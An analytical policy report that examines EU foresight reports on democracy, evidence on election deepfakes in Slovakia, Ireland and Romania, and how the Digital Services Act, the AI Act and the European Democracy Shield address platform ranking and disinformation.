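Campaigners and propagandists do use deepfakes. In *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), the International Panel on the Information Environment counted 215 incidents involving generative AI, and found them in 80% of the 50 national elections it examined. It attributed about a fifth of the incidents to foreign actors, and almost half had no known source. The counts are drawn from what others had reported and do not measure any effect on votes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 cases they examined for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

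The best-known European case is from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes. His party came second with 18%, behind Robert Fico's Smer with almost 23%. If the recording decided first place by moving voters directly from Šimečka's party to Smer, it would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters, or roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for his party. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) warned against attributing the result to the recording, because Slovak voters already had little trust in their institutions and prominent politicians were spreading pro-Russian disinformation themselves.

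Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake made to look like a bulletin from the public broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. The video may have misled some of her supporters, but her margin was far too large for it to have changed the result.

Laboratory evidence suggests that fake video is no more deceptive than other fake media. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,750 Americans fabricated political scandals. Many participants believed the deepfakes, but no more than they believed the same stories as text or audio. However, the researchers made their videos in 2020, and current ones are far more convincing. Labelling deepfakes may help less than policymakers hope. In *The Continued Influence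 of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake confession and told some of them that it was fake. Many who believed the warning still let the video influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

Deepfakes can also do harm by giving politicians an excuse to deny true reports. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans for *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians could win back support by dismissing a true report of a scandal as misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. If voters stop trusting video, the tactic could work there too.

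No study has shown that a deepfake changed the outcome of a national election. The Commission's wording, "already capable of", could still be accurate, because a small effect could decide a close race. But its general reference to recent elections does not establish even a small effect.

### The critics and the Commission's reply

Damen's comparison of the report to a political agenda fits the passage on democracy well. The Commission described current problems and listed what it intended to do, but did not consider how any of the problems might develop. It called for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes" about the dominance of a few AI companies, but included no scenarios.

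The European Economic and Social Committee found the report "too close to existing political trajectories" and asked for optimistic, pessimistic and highly disruptive scenarios. It wanted the Commission to test its proposals against disruptions such as the emergence of a "tech titan". The phrase comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose list of 25 possible disruptions the Commission had cited. At the Committee's expert hearing in January 2026, Rafał Kierzenkowski of the OECD said that a platform's dominance could give a private company geopolitical influence of its own. The Commission's "tech billionaires" are an early version of this. The Commission could have used a scenario to examine what the EU would do if the owner of a dominant platform backed a party in an election and refused to follow EU rules.

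The Committee also noted that the Commission had described threats to democracy without examining the EU's own institutions. It recommended testing whether the EU's administration could cope with the use of AI in its regulatory and executive work.

More dramatic scenarios would not automatically make foresight better. At the hearing, Alice Ekman of the EU Institute for Security Studies warned against attractive but groundless stories of disruption, and wanted analysts to start from present facts. Chris Earney of the UN Futures Lab argued that foresight loses its relevance when detached from real decisions and budgets. Some connection to current policy is therefore useful. But in the 2025 report, the Commission neither tested its policies against different futures nor gave good sources for several of its statements about the present.

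According to the EU Policy Lab's *Resilience in a shifting world* (2025), more than 50 people took part in a foresight workshop and consultations, and sorted over 50 risks into three groups. "Black swans" are rare and unpredictable events, "black elephants" are well-known problems that people ignore, and "black jellyfish" look harmless until they multiply. Participants put "extreme ideologies amplified by social media" among the jellyfish. Analysts could have started a useful scenario from this by asking how many people such ideologies would have to reach before they disrupted a parliament or an election. The Commission published this account in November, two months after the report, which does not mention the three groups.

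In its follow-up to the Committee's opinion, the Commission wrote that the 2025 edition was the first of a new mandate and had set up a framework for later ones. It said that from 2026 a "robust foresight process", including alternative scenarios, would inform the reports. It had already promised this in nearly the same words in the 2025 report. It did not respond to the Committee's request for a record of its method.

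The 2026 edition was still "upcoming" when the Commission wrote that reply. The call for evidence, which Europalov reproduces, was open from 11 December 2025 to 22 January 2026. It announced an analysis of how the EU can shape its long-term role in the world, and the EU Policy Lab expects the report to address the need for a new "narrative for the EU". The call does not mention disinformation, deepfakes or platforms. Foreign information manipulation would fit easily into the report's geopolitical subject, but feed algorithms and deepfakes made by domestic campaigns would be much easier to leave out.

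## How the reports relate to the Digital Services Act and the European Democracy Shield

The Commission's 2025 foresight report makes no proposal on how platforms rank posts, a subject the DSA already covers. Since August 2023, the DSA has required the largest platforms to examine their ranking systems for risks to elections and public debate, and to reduce those risks.

### The duty to assess and reduce risks

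The Commission decides which services count as very large, and its list includes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and Google Search. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company. Telegram, a common channel for Russian propaganda, reported about 41 million monthly users in the EU in early 2024, just below the threshold of 45 million.

Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to affect them seriously. These risks include harm to public debate and elections, even where no illegal content is involved. The company must consider how likely and how severe each harm is, and examine its ranking, moderation and advertising systems and how people could exploit them with fake or automated accounts.

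Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The law lists options, such as changing the ranking system or marking deepfakes, but the company chooses among them. Suppose a platform's engineers find that 2,000 fake accounts can push a video into a million feeds overnight because the algorithm gives great weight to early likes. They could give less weight to likes from new accounts and repeat the test. If the same accounts now reach only 50,000 feeds, the measure works without anyone having to decide whether the video is true.

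Every year, the company pays an independent auditor to check whether it has complied, and publishes the results. There is no agreed level of acceptable risk to an election, so an auditor can confirm that a company has followed a procedure without establishing that voters are any safer. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is meant to make these general duties more concrete. It is the former Code of Practice, which gained formal status under the DSA on 1 July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission considers compliance when it judges how a platform handles disinformation. During elections, the Code's rapid response system lets fact-checkers and civil society groups alert platforms to urgent cases. However, companies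 can choose which commitments to accept. For example, Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos.

Deepfakes also fall under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, but EU legislators gave those with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The disclosure duty does not cover people who make deepfakes for non-professional purposes, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore it. Voters therefore still depend on platforms to detect the deepfakes that worry election authorities most.

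### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote, although most polls had placed him far behind. He had declared no campaign spending and owed much of his visibility to TikTok. On 4 December, Romania's president released intelligence documents describing some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

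The documents described coordinated activity but did not show how many votes it had won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so roughly one in six of his voters would have had to stay home for him to miss the second round. It was also unclear who was responsible. The documents pointed to methods Russia had used elsewhere. But the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied meaning to help him. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

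The European Commission has a narrower question to answer than the Romanian court did. It has to prove only that TikTok failed to assess or reduce the risk properly, not that manipulation changed the result. It opened formal proceedings on 17 December 2024, after examining classified material from the Romanian authorities. It is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated accounts from exploiting its recommendations, and how TikTok handled paid political content, which the platform's rules prohibit. TikTok later reported that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). These removals show that TikTok was looking for manipulation, but they do not show how much it missed.

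Romania repeated the election in May 2025, after the authorities barred Georgescu from standing. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won. The TikTok case was still open on 8 October 2026, when Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission was requesting large amounts of information from the company. He added that other European elections could provide more evidence, DailyBusiness.ro reported. The DSA sets no deadline for such cases. A fine might still make platforms more careful, but the proceedings came too late to help Romanian voters in either election.

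### Other enforcement decisions

The Commission has made more progress with duties that are easier to check. On 5 December 2025, it imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about whose identity X had verified, that X's advert archive was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to data. On the same day, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advert archive. According to Curierul Național's *DSA* (2026), in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plans to correct the faults in its advert archive and in researchers' access to data, and made the plans binding. These decisions could indirectly help protect elections, because outside researchers need such data to find coordinated accounts.

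Two other cases concern the design of AI and ranking systems. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok, its built-in chatbot, which users had used to make sexualised deepfakes of real people. It also extended an older investigation of X to cover its ranking system. In November, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA, as EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026) reported. The finding concerns the exposure of children and vulnerable users to harmful content, and TikTok called it "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)). If the Commission confirms it, TikTok may have to change how it selects videos, which would be a direct intervention in a ranking system, though to protect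 users' well-being rather than elections.

### The European Democracy Shield

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented the European Democracy Shield on 12 November 2025. It has three pillars, and the Commission intends to introduce its measures gradually by 2027.

| Pillar | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Integrity of the information space | A DSA protocol for major incidents; a "blueprint" for countering foreign manipulation and disinformation; a European network of fact-checkers |
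| Institutions, elections and media | Guidance on AI in elections; a voluntary network of influencers; cooperation on the transparency of political funding; support for journalism |
| Resilience of society | Media literacy for all ages; citizenship education; more opportunities for citizens to take part in policymaking |

The best-known measure is the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which connects national authorities and EU bodies so they can share information, train together and warn one another of manipulation campaigns. For instance, if the French authorities find a network of fake accounts, they could share its technical traces so that Polish officials can look for the same network before their own election. The Centre has no power over platforms, and member states choose whether to take part.

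The Shield relies on existing binding rules, chiefly the DSA, the AI Act, the law on political advertising and the European Media Freedom Act, and creates none of its own. It also announces reviews of other rules, including the EU's rules on audiovisual media. Political parties are to make voluntary commitments on their use of AI. The EU's powers here are limited because member states are responsible for organising elections. But that does not explain why the Shield also relies on voluntary commitments from platforms, which the EU already regulates.

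The Shield has no budget of its own. The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) lists existing funding programmes without giving a total. Some sums are small: €5 million for the fact-checking network, up to €2.56 million for the European Digital Media Observatory, which links researchers and fact-checkers, and €1.29 million for a centre covering Ukraine and Moldova. These total less than €9 million, or about two cents per person in the EU. The Commission has proposed €8.6 billion for the AgoraEU programme from 2028 to 2034, but that would also pay for culture and film, and governments and the Parliament must first agree on the EU's next budget.

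Officials appear to have finished the text in a hurry. The footnote to the claim that platforms increasingly dominate the advertising market contains only a drafting instruction, "Insert latest market share stats from Eurostat."

By December 2026, the Commission had set up the main structures but had not completed several practical tools. The Centre began work in February 2026. In September it started the Stakeholder Platform, a forum for independent organisations, with the Observatory and a network of fact-checkers as its first partners. At that point, the blueprint and an election handbook were still in preparation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026). The European Commission's *The Centre opens a call for independent stakeholders* (2026) gives other organisations until 17 January 2027 to apply. The full platform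 should be running by spring.

In October, the Centre opened some of its projects to countries that hope to join the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up democratic resilience drive, extending it to candidate nations* (2026) lists among these projects crisis exercises, common methods for detecting foreign manipulation and ways of measuring "democratic resilience". The resilience dashboards that the Commission proposed in its 2020 foresight report had no indicator of disinformation, and the measurement project could fill that gap.

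### Too weak, or a threat to free speech?

Some critics think the Shield is too weak to make much difference. Sarnatska (2026), in *Brussels Is Planning the Platform Ukraine Already Built*, argued that the Centre will succeed only if its Stakeholder Platform serves people who do the practical work instead of producing reports. She wanted Ukrainian civil society groups, with their years of experience of Russian manipulation, to help design it. *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania"* (Mediafax, 2026) reported that the European Parliament, citing Romania's experience, voted in September 2026 by 420 to 220, with 26 abstentions, to call for stronger defences.

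The Commission answers that the Centre must respect national powers and will grow according to what member states need. It also points out that the DSA imposes binding duties on the largest platforms. The first point is reasonable, since national authorities are unlikely to share sensitive information under compulsion. The second would be more convincing if the Commission had concluded the TikTok case. The Commission also promised to assess each signatory's compliance with the Code of Conduct and decide on "appropriate follow-up actions", but it did not say what would happen to a company that gives up a commitment.

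Other critics fear that the EU is doing too much. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance attacked the annulment of the Romanian election as an example of European governments suppressing opinions they dislike. In December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States, along with four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. American officials accused them of promoting censorship.

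The Commission replies that the DSA does not make any opinion illegal and that platforms must respect freedom of expression when they reduce risks. Users can also challenge a platform's decision to remove a post. On the Romanian case, Regnier said the Commission only wants to make sure that an election's result reflects the voters' choice, not to decide who wins.

This reply does not entirely remove the concern. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is a vague standard, and a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover may suppress lawful posts to be safe. The Commission, which enforces the standard, is also a political body rather than an independent regulator. In August 2024, Breton published a letter reminding Elon Musk of his DSA duties just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, but critics could reasonably see it as political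 pressure. The risk is smallest when the Commission focuses on conduct such as using fake accounts.

TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026), a brief from a network of European policy institutes, distinguished constructive criticism of the Shield from attacks intended to discredit it. It also warned that illiberal politicians could co-opt the Shield. For example, a government might label domestic critics as foreign agents and use the Centre to spread the accusation. The Centre's dependence on national governments protects their powers but makes such misuse harder to prevent.

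### Comparing the dates

Ursula von der Leyen promised both policies before the foresight reports that might have inspired them.

| | Digital Services Act | European Democracy Shield |
|---|---|---|
| First promise | July 2019, in von der Leyen's first political guidelines | May 2024, in a campaign speech in Copenhagen |
| Public consultation | June to 8 September 2020 | March to May 2025 |
| Nearest foresight report | 9 September 2020 | 9 September 2025 |
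| Commission's text | Proposal on 15 December 2020 | Communication on 12 November 2025 |

The 2020 foresight report appeared one day after the DSA consultation closed. It could have influenced the details of the proposal, but it did not discuss platforms' power over public debate, so it had little to contribute on systemic risks. The 2021 and 2022 reports appeared before the EU formally adopted the law and could still have informed the negotiations. Parliament asked for a rule on deepfakes in January 2022, and the final law of October 2022 lists marking them among the measures platforms can take. However, the 2022 foresight report, published between those dates, does not mention deepfakes.

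Von der Leyen announced the Shield ten months after the 2023 foresight report, which had proposed to strengthen democracy mainly through fairness between generations. Her plan had closer models in France and Sweden, which already had agencies to counter foreign manipulation. The 2025 report appeared more than three months after the public consultation on the Shield ended. It must have been written with knowledge of the plan, because it cites the EU's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, which mentions the Shield by name.

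### Comparing the wording

The 2025 foresight report names neither the DSA nor the Shield. Omitting the DSA is hard to justify, because the report criticises algorithms without telling readers that the EU already has a law on the subject. The report does refer to the Shield indirectly, by recommending that the Commission itself propose measures on "strengthening democratic resilience and civil society", with dedicated strategies and support. The Commission published the Shield and a strategy for civil society on the same day nine weeks later, so this work was already well advanced when the report recommended it.

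The Shield communication cites the report once, together with a study by the Joint Research Centre, to support a list of problems that includes polarisation, declining trust and threats to elections. The Council of the EU's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) is the same communication with a cover note, so it does not count as a second document that cites the report.

The report and the Shield share a nearly identical sentence, which states that "algorithm-based, personalised sources" increasingly shape people's views and limit "the shared space for democratic debate". The report adds that this debate should rest on shared facts and evidence. The Shield omits this and gives no source for the sentence. The Shield may have taken the sentence from the report, or both may have taken it from the same internal draft. The publication dates don't show which happened, because work on the two documents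 overlapped. Even if the sentence came from the report, it only describes the problem and proposes no measure against it.

The foresight report stated flatly that social media is driving polarisation. The Shield says more cautiously that ranking by engagement "risks amplifying" disinformation and divisions, which fits the experimental evidence better. The Shield also does not repeat the warnings about tech billionaires and neural data, the most distinctive parts of the report's account of democracy.
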